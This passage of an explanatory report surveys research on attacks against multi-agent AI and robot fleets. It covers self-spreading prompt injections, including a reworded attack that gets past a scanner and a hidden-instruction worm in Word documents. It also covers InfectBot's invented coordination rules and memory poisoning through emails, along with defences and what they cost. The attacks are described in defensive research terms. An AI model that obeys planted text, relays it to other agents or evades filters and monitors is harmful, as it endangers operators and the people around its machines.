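Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infected share settles at 95 to 97%, depending on the model. If they clean up half, it settles at 37 to 58%. With one contact per cycle and half cleaned up, the infection dies out. The five contacts and the even mixing of agents are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because people may notice strange requests and other messages compete for an agent's attention.

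They also tested defences on four of the models:

- Written warnings in the agent's own instructions cut the success rate from 65% to 55%, and the most specific version cut it to 37%.
- Blocking shell commands stopped the attacker's command every time. But 75% of agents still saved the text and 70% still passed it on.
- A sandbox, which discards the agent's changes to its files at the end of a session, brought all stages to zero.

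The second result matters most for machines, because an operator who forbids dangerous actions and then watches for misbehaving robots would see nothing wrong while the text spread through the fleet. The sandbox works because it prevents the agent from rewriting its own startup instructions, whatever the model outputs. It is unclear how much this hinders ordinary work, since an agent may have good reasons to keep a change. None of 82 readable configuration files published by OpenClaw users had the sandbox switched on. Published files may not represent all installations, but that alone is unlikely to explain why none of them used the sandbox.

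A reworded version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate program with a security scanner for add-ons. The scanner blocked the original attack every time, but the reworded version got past it and succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw.

### From one framework to another

In the OpenClaw tests, every agent ran the same software. Zha and Wang tested whether hostile text could cross between different programs, using three open-source frameworks whose names they withhold. Their attack needs one message in a channel that an agent reads. The agent writes the message, or a version of it, into a file that the framework checks on a schedule. At the next check, the agent reads the text and passes it on, with no human involved.

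The text travelled three hops, both within each framework and in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. Its speed depended mainly on the time between scheduled checks, which corresponds to a round in the equation. An agent with few permissions could also influence one with many, because the second agent acted on the message with its own permissions. In a fleet, a camera drone with no controls of its own could influence a planner that directs every vehicle.

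The evidence is thinner than for AgentWorm. Zha and Wang report a 100% success rate for both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran. Both models are now old. The study shows that such a crossing is possible but gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

When Zha and Wang switched off messaging, the attack text stayed in one agent's files but could not spread. It still spread when they switched off only file writing, though it did not persist. Preventing both spread and persistence required switching off both features, and an agent without them could hardly do its job. Their defence instead tracks where text came from. An agent with dangerous permissions may not read back a file that contains untrusted text, and an agent that has just read outside material temporarily loses those permissions. They prove that this stops the spread,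 provided the software catches every relevant read and action. In tests on one framework, it blocked the attacks they had built.

Before publication, Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the OpenClaw developers, and Zha and Wang reported theirs to the maintainers of all three frameworks. Neither team describes a fix made in response, so an operator cannot assume that a newer version is safe.

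### How much a warning helps

Researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL simulated six agents working on code together, and also a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw, according to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026). In one test, they passed hostile text through 20 agents in a row, deleting everything between steps except one personality file. All four texts with practical goals, such as deleting files, reached the end. Some had changed along the way and infected new agents more successfully than the originals.

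This differs from AgentWorm, where directly copied messages faded after about three hops. Defenders therefore can't rely on messages fading as agents retell them. Retelling can also produce a version that spreads to more agents.

A single paragraph warning the agents about such texts almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions against Claude Haiku 4.5, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. Written warnings worked much less well for Zhang and colleagues, and more than a third of attacks still got through. They used different models, and in their tests the agent often read the warning and the hostile text in the same file and gave both equal weight. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including, but its effect has to be measured on the model in use.

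More capable models were not reliably better at resisting the texts. GPT-5.4 ignored one text in the coding simulation but was as vulnerable as the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the text in its own file, deleted it and warned its partner. Agents with a concrete list of tasks spread the texts less than idle ones, which is mildly reassuring for robots with assigned tasks.

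None of these tests involved a physical machine. The values of β and γ for a robot fleet depend on its software and message links, so the operator has to measure them on that fleet.

### Spread outside the laboratory

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public report of an attacker spreading self-copying text through agents in service. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its automated testing system had found such text in simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the text into their own emails and files, with no effect outside the simulated tools. OpenAI plans to train future models against it. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) covers a separate prototype of malware that uses AI to adapt as it spreads, which is a different problem from text that agents follow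 as instructions.

Agents can reach each other in unplanned places. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a public programmers' wiki with no attacker involved, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

The closest case to a real outbreak involves Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which people use every day. The security researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document where Copilot could read them but a person could not see them. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that when somebody used the document as a source for a new file, Copilot followed the hidden instructions and copied them into that file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix, but did not release the hostile text.

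This was a demonstration, and Joos mentions no victims. The infection also spreads only when a person uses an infected document as a source for a new one, so each round takes as long as writing the next report.

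## Deciding which agents may talk and checking what they say

A false claim can spread through a group of robots without self-replicating text. If one robot accepts the claim and repeats it in an ordinary status report, the others may act on it. The operator can remove links between agents or check messages before a robot acts on them. Both measures can also hinder legitimate coordination, and far fewer studies have measured this effect than have measured attacks.

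### Why a colleague's word counts for more

Suppose a stranger tells a patrol robot to enter a restricted aisle, and the robot refuses because it has a rule against this. The stranger then persuades a second robot that the aisle is open, and the second robot reports this to the first. The first robot now receives what looks like an ordinary report about the warehouse, not a request it could refuse, and the message does not show that the claim came from a stranger.

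Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none. The problem affects software-only agents as well as physical ones. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a harmful command when another agent sent it, even if the model had resisted the same command from a person.

Liu and colleagues say a receiver needs to establish who made a claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. A plain text message may establish none of these.

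### InfectBot

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, tested how far one misled robot can mislead its team. Their attack, InfectBot, requires only a conversation with one robot, the entry robot, and no access to its model's internals. The attacker first gets the entry robot to adopt an invented coordination rule, which it passes on to the other robots. The forbidden actions follow once the team has accepted the rule.

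The simulated robots messaged each other directly and had no central planner. They had three tasks. On patrol, they had to stay in their assigned zones. In a hospital, they had to keep out of private areas and not misuse their cameras. On escort duty, they had to hold formation around a robot with hazardous cargo.

The results use three measures, all of them easy to misread:

- **Obedience** is the share of accepted requests that the entry robot carried out. It leaves out refused requests, so a score of 1.00 does not mean that the robot agreed to everything.
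- **Infectiousness** scores unsafe behaviour in the other robots from 0 to 1. A violation counts for more if the message behind it came through several robots. A score of 0.90 therefore does not mean that 90% of the robots misbehaved.
- **Stealthiness** is $M/(A+M)$, where $M$ is the number of messages between robots and $A$ the number from the attacker. At 0.81, the attacker sent about one message in five. The score does not show whether a monitor would have noticed.

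| Task | Model | Rounds to compromise all robots | Infectiousness | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Patrol | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Patrol | Kimi K2 | 8.8 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Patrol | GPT-4o | 5.8 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Patrol | GPT-5.1 | 4.4 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Hospital | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.3 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Hospital | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
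| Hospital | Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Escort | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Escort | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Escort | Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Gemini had the highest infectiousness, 0.90, but its compromise took 12.2 rounds. The fastest compromise, on Kimi K2, took three rounds and had an infectiousness of 0.63.

A model's ability to refuse direct requests was a poor guide to how well its team would resist compromise. GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 on a test of such requests, yet its patrol team was the quickest to be fully compromised. It was the newest model in the study, but OpenAI has since replaced it, so the exact figures may not apply to a robot bought today.

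Huang and colleagues recorded 832 unsafe events, of which 61.5% followed from messages that other robots had forwarded and 10.3% from messages that had travelled at least five hops. An operator who monitors only the robot that talks to the public would miss most of these events.

### Three wiring patterns

In a follow-up from August 2026, Huang and colleagues compared peer discussion alone, a central plan followed by peer discussion, and a planner with feedback. They also added a second attacker, an insider who controls a robot and sends messages in its name. The original outsider can still only talk to one robot. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3.

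The summary of the paper gives two large percentages for peers alone and one for each of the other patterns, but these measure different things:

- **96.7% for peers alone.** In this share of cases, the entry robot passed on the outsider's claim and at least one colleague took it up. It is an average for robots whose instructions contained no safety rules, and the figure with rules was 92.9%. It does not count unsafe actions.
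- **100% for peers alone.** This covers only the cases in which a colleague had taken up the claim. In all of them, the attacker's follow-up messages led to a forbidden action or spread the claim further.
- **97.8% for a central plan, then peers.** This matches 44 of 45 possible violations in one test, a patrol by ground robots and drones. A possible violation is a specific forbidden outcome, such as a particular robot leaving its zone. The robots did have safety rules here.
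- **88.3% for a planner with feedback.** This matches 53 of 60 possible violations with GPT-3.5 and no safety rules. With rules, the number fell to 23. GPT-4o reached only 4 even without them.

The figures can't be used to rank the patterns, partly because the peers-only pattern ran on different tasks from the other two. The two patterns with a planner both ran on the air-and-ground patrol and on a job in which robots match items to suitable carriers. The next table compares these two by the percentage of possible violations that occurred when the robots had safety rules. "Plan first" means a central plan followed by peer discussion.

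| Task and model | Outsider, plan first | Outsider, feedback | Insider, plan first | Insider, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, GPT-3.5 | 98 | 16 | 75 | 58 |
| Patrol, GPT-4o | 69 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Patrol, Qwen3 | 98 | 7 | 45 | 10 |
| Matching, GPT-3.5 | 37 | 38 | 70 | 42 |
| Matching, GPT-4o | 17 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Matching, Qwen3 | 17 | 13 | 36 | 20 |

Against an outsider, the planner with feedback did better in five of the six rows and about the same in the other. The robots in this pattern cannot message each other, so a false claim has to get past the planner to reach another robot. Against an insider, the advantage was smaller, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on both tasks with feedback.

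Under plan first, the outsider caused far fewer violations in the matching task than on patrol, probably because matching requires a robot to inspect an item before handing it over, so a claim alone is not enough.

Safety rules in each robot's instructions helped, but not enough. They raised the average score on a test of direct unsafe requests from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100 and had almost no effect on ordinary work. But in the patrol test, 98% of possible violations occurred even though Qwen3 had those rules.

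### A gate that checks claims

Huang and colleagues then built the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, a program between sender and receiver. Provenance is a record of who produced a claim and on what evidence. The gate handles each message in three steps:

1. It identifies the kind of claim, using the message and the data attached to it.
2. It looks for support, such as a robot's own inspection result or a verified record from the planner. It then labels the claim as verified, unverified, contradictory or in need of a local check.
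3. It delivers verified messages unchanged. It puts a warning in front of all others, which states that the claim does not prove that an area is clear, a job finished or an action approved.

The gate does not block any claims, so each one still reaches the receiving model, which determines how to use it. The table shows how often violations occurred with and without the gate.

| Pattern and task | Attacker | Without gate | With gate |
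|---|---|---|---|
| Peers alone, patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| Peers alone, patrol | Insider | 100% | 55.6% |
| Plan first, air-and-ground patrol | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Plan first, air-and-ground patrol | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Planner with feedback, matching | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Planner with feedback, matching | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% |

On average, violations fell from 70.0% to 36.6% of attempts, but the gate barely hindered the insider on the air-and-ground patrol. The test was small, with three runs per case and Qwen3 as the only model. Other models might respond differently to the warnings.

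In two of the outsider cases, the robots repeated the false claim more often with the gate than without it. Huang and colleagues think the robots were restating the claim while marking it as unverified. An operator who counts appearances of a false claim in the logs could therefore conclude that the gate had made things worse.

The study does not report how much time or computing the gate adds, or whether it reduces completed work. Some extra work seems likely, because an honest robot that reports a clear aisle without an inspection record also gets a warning, and another robot may then go and check the aisle. A stricter gate could hold back unverified messages. It would no longer depend on how a model interprets a warning, but it could delay a genuine report of a fire.

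### Fewer links and fixed formats

Removing unnecessary links between agents limits how many others a compromised agent can reach, which slows the spread described by the equation in the previous section. But agents also use links to send corrections. In Chen and colleagues' box-carrying test, cutting the robots' feedback to the planner would have closed one route for an attack, but the team would also have lost most of its ability to do the job.

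Results from software agents are another reason not to pick a layout by reputation. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared layouts across six models and three sets of tasks. A star, in which one central agent connects all the others, was the riskiest layout on one set and the safest multi-agent layout on the other two. The robot results above favour a planner with feedback, but they come from only two tasks, so the operator should test the layout on the fleet's own work.

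*SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent groups (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), points out that blocking one step of an attack does not protect the system if another route stays open. For example, robots that can no longer message each other may still read the same data store, so an attack could spread through that instead.

The operator can also restrict the form of the messages that remain. Huang and colleagues recommend that each claim include its type, source, evidence, authorisation, scope and age. Ordinary software can then reject an approval without evidence, or a day-old report that an aisle is clear, before a language model reads it.

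Messages in a fixed format can still be false. The insider in the follow-up used only the system's normal message types, and the attacks still worked. A fixed format also limits what uncompromised robots can report, because its designers may not have anticipated every problem, such as a leaking pallet. A free-text field removes that limit but also lets an attacker write arbitrary messages to other agents. One compromise is to send free text only to a human operator, who then has to read it.

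### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a robot computes from a message and a secret key. Other robots check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key sent exactly those words, so an attacker can't pose as a made-up robot or change messages on the network without being detected.

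Signatures would have stopped neither attacker in the follow-up, because both could have false claims sent with valid signatures. The insider controls a real robot and would presumably control its signing key too. The outsider misleads an uncompromised robot, which would then sign the false claim itself.

A claim can lose its origin when agents relay it. If robot A tells B that an aisle is clear and B passes this on to C, C sees only B's signature unless B attaches A's original message. Yang and colleagues note that summaries and translations can also remove a claim's origin. The system therefore has to keep the original signed claim alongside any later version.

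Signatures give the operator a reliable record of who sent what, which can help find an agent that keeps sending bad messages. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested a rule that removes an agent if a checker flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. Together with a filter on individual messages, the rule cut attack success from 90.3% to 1.8% in one test on a chain of software agents. It removed no honest agents in runs without an attack. But an agent that lies only occasionally would stay below the threshold. InfectBot also took over whole teams in 3 to 12 rounds, perhaps before the record would be long enough to use.

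Somebody also has to issue the keys, protect them and cancel them when a robot is lost. Liu and colleagues cite findings that key storage and configuration in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, can remain open to attack even when the framework's security features are switched on. Little evidence exists on how to admit robots to a group or expel them during operation. Of the 44 evaluation studies Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the membership fixed, which would not suit a fleet that borrows robots from a contractor.

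### Authority by role

An agent's identity becomes more useful when the operator ties it to permissions. A patrol drone might be allowed to report smoke but not to open a door or approve a handover. Software outside the language model has to enforce these permissions, as it does the limits on what a sign may influence.

A security check has to trace a request back to its source and verify that the source had the right to start the action. Checking only the last sender is not enough. Yang and colleagues describe an attack on software agents in which hostile outside content passed through trusted agents to one that could write code or send email. Each handover looked valid by itself.

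Strict roles also slow a team down when something breaks. If the only robot allowed to approve a handover loses its connection, the others have to wait for a person or a deputy named in advance to approve it. A deputy keeps work moving but gives an attacker a second robot worth compromising. If a robot has already passed its permission on to others, they may still be able to use it after the original is cancelled.

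### A second report

An independent second report is the only one of these choices that tests whether a claim is true. If one robot reports an aisle is clear, another can look at it, or a fixed sensor can check for an obstacle. This takes time, ties up a second machine and may be impossible where only one robot can see the area.

It is hard to ensure that a second robot's report is independent of the first's. Robots with the same model or data can make the same mistake, and after an InfectBot attack several of them may be repeating one original claim. The second robot should therefore make its own observation before it receives the first robot's report.

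Voting has the same weakness. In a group of $n$ agents, classical voting protocols can tolerate $f$ faulty or hostile members only if

$$f < \frac{n}{3}$$

Seven robots can thus tolerate two compromised members but not three. The rule protects agreement among the uncompromised robots, but if they all read the same false record, they will all vote for it. A spreading attack also raises $f$, the number of compromised robots, while the group is still deciding.

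*ORBIT* (2026) is a set of security tests for groups of software agents. On software repair tasks, a monitor cut the success rate of attacks through a compromised agent by 60 percentage points. However, no defence measurably reduced attacks in which agents colluded.

### What the controls cost in teamwork

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigne-Lefebvre, 2025) found signs that defences that made simulated agents more resistant to harmful instructions also tended to make them less willing to accept harmless but unusual requests. Some researchers call this loss of cooperation a "security tax". The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be better at distinguishing harmful instructions from harmless requests. But robots will send unusual requests in emergencies, when refusals do the most harm.

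*ORBIT* includes newer measurements. In one of its defences, a second model reads outside material and gives the main model only a summary. In tests with GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded against this design, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 80.8%. The sample was small, so that drop could be due to chance. A more careful comparison on the same software repair tasks found a loss of 9.2 percentage points, with a likely range of 4.5 to 14. The summaries left out details that the main model needed.

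Without a defence, the attacks in that first test succeeded only about 3% of the time, so the operator would have accepted a noticeable drawback to remove a small risk. An operator might reject the defence if that 3% is the chance of opening the wrong parcel locker, but might use it if the fleet moves hazardous cargo.

Nobody seems to have measured how much restricting and checking robots' messages reduces the work they complete. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists secure coordination without a loss of efficiency as an open problem. An operator can get a first estimate by running the same ordinary shift with and without a control, then comparing finished jobs, waiting time and the number of legitimate messages delayed by the control. If the control causes large losses or delays, the operator can apply the strictest checks only to claims that lead to an action that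 is hard to undo, such as handing over a parcel or entering an area with people in it.

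## Protecting the memory that agents share

Checking live messages does nothing about a false claim already in memory. Deleting the record containing it may not be enough either, because other entries may already repeat the claim.

### The life of one false entry

Suppose the agents in a warehouse read supplier emails and write notes to a shared memory. An attacker sends them a false notice that aisle 7 is closed because of a damaged rack.

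1. **Writing.** An agent reads the email and makes a note that aisle 7 is closed.
2. **Storage.** The memory system shortens the note and links it to other records about the aisle.
3. **Retrieval.** The next day, robot 12 has to fetch a pallet from aisle 7. Its agent searches the store and finds the note.
4. **Action.** Robot 12 takes a detour through aisle 9.
5. **Summary.** At the end of the shift, the agent records that robot 12 used aisle 9 because aisle 7 was closed.

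The summary is an accurate account of the detour, but it repeats the false claim and leaves out the email. If the operator deletes the original note, the next search for aisle 7 still returns the summary. The summary may look like better evidence than the note because it seems to come from a robot that was there. Every robot that takes the same detour can add another summary like it.

### From planted records to ordinary emails

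The best-known early attacks assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. AgentPoison (2024) put hostile records directly into an agent's memory. MINJA (2025) used only conversation to get an agent to carry out a harmful plan and save it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that an outsider would normally need a user's login for either attack.

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted both attacks to groups of eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker. With no defence and the model Qwen3.5, the other five agents gave final answers that were wrong and drew on poisoned memory 51% of the time in the MINJA test and 35% in the AgentPoison test. With Gemma 4, also undefended, the figures were 75% and 69%. Some of those answers might have been wrong even without the poisoned memory.

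Torres and colleagues built GhostWriter, an attack that needs only an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker emails a false new address for a colleague, and the agent saves it. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tried 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each agent had built up a memory of a simulated working week. The hostile content reached memory in about 98% of attempts, and it then changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. This second rate was lowest, at 28%, for a design that stores past attempts as examples instead of facts.

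Ordinary filters missed most of the injected text. When Torres and colleagues told a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the texts phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught no texts of either kind. The notice about aisle 7 is phrased as a fact, so a filter that looks for commands would probably let it through.

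### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced hostile text through five open-source memory systems. An agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The attacker added text only once, to a tool result during the first task. Before each later task, the agent received the results of a memory search, and after the task, the system stored a new record.

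The table covers 93 such series with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. All figures are percentages. The number before each arrow is for plain hostile text, and the number after it is for text that another model repeatedly rewrote to suit the memory system. A derived entry is one the system wrote or altered after the first task and which contains the hostile content.

| System | Text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Retrievals that included a derived entry |
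|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98 | 90 → 93 | 21 → 44 | 40 → 63 |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100 | 33 → 31 | 8 → 9 | 18 → 37 |
| Letta | 99 → 96 | 65 → 72 | 15 → 46 | 23 → 54 |
| Mem0 | 61 → 77 | 57 → 72 | 8 → 21 | 22 → 46 |
| Memora | 98 → 99 | 86 → 93 | 20 → 30 | 38 → 52 |

Storing the hostile text was rarely an obstacle, except in Mem0, which loses some of it when extracting separate facts from each session. The systems differed more in what they returned. Graphiti keeps a fairly complete record of each session, but its searches return short facts about how things are related. In one run, it stored the full text but left it out of the search results.

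Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test deletion, but the last column suggests how often derived entries might remain after someone deleted the original. With rewritten text, about half of all retrievals included a derived entry, which a search might still have found after the deletion. The share could be higher in some products, because these tests left retrieved memories out of the record saved after each task. Hostile content could therefore pass into new entries only through what the agent said or did, or when the system rewrote an old note.

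The attack is weaker when the memory already holds harmless conversations. In a harder test with tasks from all four areas, the memory held about 48 of them when the hostile text arrived. With Memora, the agent then obeyed the text in 5.3% of later tasks, the highest rate in this test, and at least once in 45% of the series. With Letta it never obeyed, but when the same test started with an empty memory, it still obeyed in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after the attack. An operator who tests a newly installed memory therefore learns little about how the same system will behave after a year of use. All of these memories held text about office work, and a robot's store of places and images could behave differently.

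### A cure that spreads like the infection

For the image attack in *Agent Smith*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, proposed a harmless image that spreads in the same way as the hostile one. The operator needs control of only a few guarded agents:

1. A guarded agent chats like any other, while a language model inspects its answers for harmful content.
2. If an answer looks harmful, the agent picks out the image that led to it.
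3. The agent makes small changes to that image, or to a harmless one, until the retrieval software ranks it above the hostile image. This is the cure.
4. The agent replaces the hostile image in its album with the cure, and sends the cure to partners in later chats.
5. An infected partner saves the cure. Its next search returns the cure instead of the hostile image, so it answers normally and passes on the cure.

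Whether the group recovers depends on two probabilities. Let ε be the chance that a cured agent asking the question converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected agent converts a cured one back. Once every agent is either infected (share i) or cured (share c), random pairing gives

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{(\eta - \varepsilon)\, i c}{2}$$

The infected share falls if ε > η. For example, with ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2, it drops from 90% to 10% in about 22 rounds. Wu and colleagues state the condition as ε ≥ η, but when the two are equal, the flows cancel out and the share does not fall. Their proof also assumes that chat histories are very long and that agents recover only through the cure.

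In a test with 128 agents, four of them guarded, the cure cut the share of agents infected in round 50 from 94–99%, depending on the attack, to at most 3%. But it arrived late, because a guarded agent has to receive the hostile image before it can make a cure. Even with the cure, 55 to 78% of agents were infected at the peak, and 84 to 92% had been infected at least once by round 32. Using sixteen guarded agents lowered the peak to about 40%. In a fleet of robots, this delay could be dangerous even if each robot takes only one harmful action before it is cured.

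The inspecting model missed 12.5% of harmful answers in a single pass, but it did not need to be more accurate because guarded agents usually saw the hostile image several times. Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtained the cure and built a stronger hostile image from it. This caused another outbreak with a much lower peak.

The method assumes that the defender has full access to the guarded agents, including their models and retrieval software. The other agents must also search in much the same way, so that their searches retrieve the cure image from their own albums. In the experiment, every agent used the same model. A fleet with mixed software, or with a common store instead of separate albums, would need a different design. The operator would also be sending robots an image built to manipulate their searches, and if some of the robots belong to other owners, those owners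 might not accept this.

### Removing the image instead of outcompeting it

A cured agent keeps retrieving the cure, and the hostile image can stay in its album. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that this suppresses the infection without restoring the agent, and makes the agents' answers alike. Over 64 rounds, the images that agents retrieved under attack had 41 to 60% of the variety found in an unattacked group when Cowpox was used, and 27 to 29% when there was no defence. Wu and colleagues had themselves noted that guarded agents tend to send only one or two cures, which can make conversations monotonous. In a warehouse robot, searches would no longer find useful pictures that are still in its memory.

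Ma and colleagues have each agent test itself before it talks to others. It holds practice conversations between several invented personalities, four by default. A clean agent picks different images for different personalities, while an infected one keeps picking the hostile image. The variety of the choices is their entropy,

$$E = -\sum_I P(I)\log P(I)$$

where P(I) is the share of practice chats that retrieved image I. If every chat retrieves the same image, E is zero. The agent counts as infected if both E and the variety of its answers fall below limits taken from clean agents.

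The repair depends on how long the infected image has been in the album. If the agent's answers have changed sharply since its last self-test, the infection is probably new, so the software deletes the latest image and chat record. Otherwise it splits the album in half, repeats the test on each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected until three or fewer images remain, which it then deletes.

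With this defense, at most 5.5% of agents were ever infected in groups of 128 that started with four infected. With Cowpox, nearly all agents were infected in most of the same tests. In a separate test of the repair on 1,000 agents, 80% of them infected, the repair removed 97.7% of the hostile images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. Deleting the newer half of each album removed only 51.7% of the hostile images.

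The self-test also wrongly flagged 6 to 7% of clean agents, and running it with four personalities took twice as long as with one. Every agent has to run the test, whereas Cowpox needs only a few guarded agents. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade the test, but they did not try an attack designed to do so. Their results tables contain identical rows for two attack settings and for two models, so some of the figures are probably copying errors.

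A false fact would be harder to detect. The test detects items that turn up in every search, but the note about aisle 7 turns up only when somebody asks about aisle 7. A robot that watches one loading bay all day might also fail the variety test even though nothing is wrong with it.

### Checks before an entry becomes common

MAPLE-Guard is designed for text and checks each entry at four points: when an agent writes it, when a search retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. It uses fixed rules to give each entry a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the entry's source, history and any suspicious phrases. Source and history carry 44% of the weight, so an entry from a doubtful source stays suspect even if its text looks harmless. The risk limit is lower for sharing (0.34) than for retrieval (0.48), so an agent can keep using an entry that is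 too risky to share.

Xiong and colleagues compared three versions on a software task with Gemma 4:

| Version | Tasks solved | Wrong answers that drew on poison |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Check at retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four checks, without feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

In the full version, the guard receives feedback after each task on whether the answer was correct, and lowers its trust in the entries that contributed to wrong answers. Without this feedback, it did little better than checking entries when they are retrieved. Warehouse staff can often check whether an aisle was blocked, but a rescue team may not know for days whether a report was true.

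In another test, removing the check on sharing did the most damage. The share of tasks solved fell from 73.6 to 60.0%, and the share of wrong answers that drew on poisoned memory rose from 0.9 to 14.5%. An operator with time for only one manual check should probably check sharing. The guard was much less useful in larger groups, where it reduced the share of such answers from 26.5 to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3 to 21.8% with 50. It also depends on accurate records of where entries came from, and an attacker may be able to forge those records.

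Torres and colleagues tested a policy that decides what may enter memory at all. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), trust (r), origin (o) and type (t). Software admits it if

$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

Plain facts have t = 0, so the second condition never excludes them. The false notice about aisle 7 would get in even with no trust (r = 0) if the model rated it as highly useful. This may be why the setting still admitted at least 70% of hostile texts with the GPT and Gemini models. The strictest setting also checks whether an entry could redirect the agent or contradicts what it already knows. It admitted an average of 15% of hostile texts with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. None of these attackers knew about the defence.

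### What each measure costs in lost knowledge

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory product that records the **provenance** of each entry: its writer, the route by which it arrived, the writer's trust score at the time and every later change. Recording provenance does not by itself delete any entries. To find the summary about robot 12's detour, an operator also needs a list of the entries that the agent that wrote it had read beforehand.

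With such a list, the operator could delete everything that descends from a false entry, but this can also remove true records. In A-MEM, 90% of later tasks retrieved the plain hostile text, so deleting every record written after such a retrieval would have removed nearly everything the agent had learned since the attack, most of it true. In Graphiti, it would have removed about a third. Quarantining those records and restoring the ones that a robot or a person can confirm would be less wasteful.

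**Separate stores** for trusted and untrusted material keep doubtful notes away from most of the fleet, but also block true warnings from unfamiliar sources that some robots need. None of these studies measured that loss separately, though the MAPLE-Guard test results reflect it together with the effects of the guard's other checks. With no attacker present, the full guard lowered the share of tasks solved in three of ten comparisons, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and raised it in the other seven.

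That result also applies to **approval** of entries before they are shared, as long as software does the approving. The policy that Torres and colleagues tested had a similarly small downside in most cases. In their detailed results for A-MEM, stricter settings lowered the match between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama, though, even the mildest setting blocked many legitimate entries. If a person approves entries instead, true reports also have to wait until someone reads them.

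**Expiry** suits facts that a robot can easily check again. A blocked-aisle report might last an hour, while a floor's weight limit should stay until somebody changes it. A derived entry should inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise, the summary in the warehouse example would expire after the false note it came from, because it has a later date. None of these studies tested expiry dates directly. The nearest evidence is from Cowpox, where agents with small albums dropped both hostile images and the cure sooner. Fewer agents were infected at the peak, but more were infected at some point.

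**Rollback** to a clean copy removes the original entry and those derived from it, if the copy predates the attack. It also removes every true entry made since the copy. If 200 robots each write 50 entries per shift, going back three shifts discards 30,000 entries. The operator can reduce the loss by keeping frequent copies and a separate log of raw observations, such as positions and camera images, which the system can use to rebuild part of the memory. The log needs the same care as the memory because it can also contain hostile content, such as a photograph of a hostile sign.

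## Group failures that need no attacker

A group of robots can also fail without an attacker. Robots that run the same model can all make the same mistake, one robot can treat another's error as evidence, and agents can start to coordinate in ways nobody planned.

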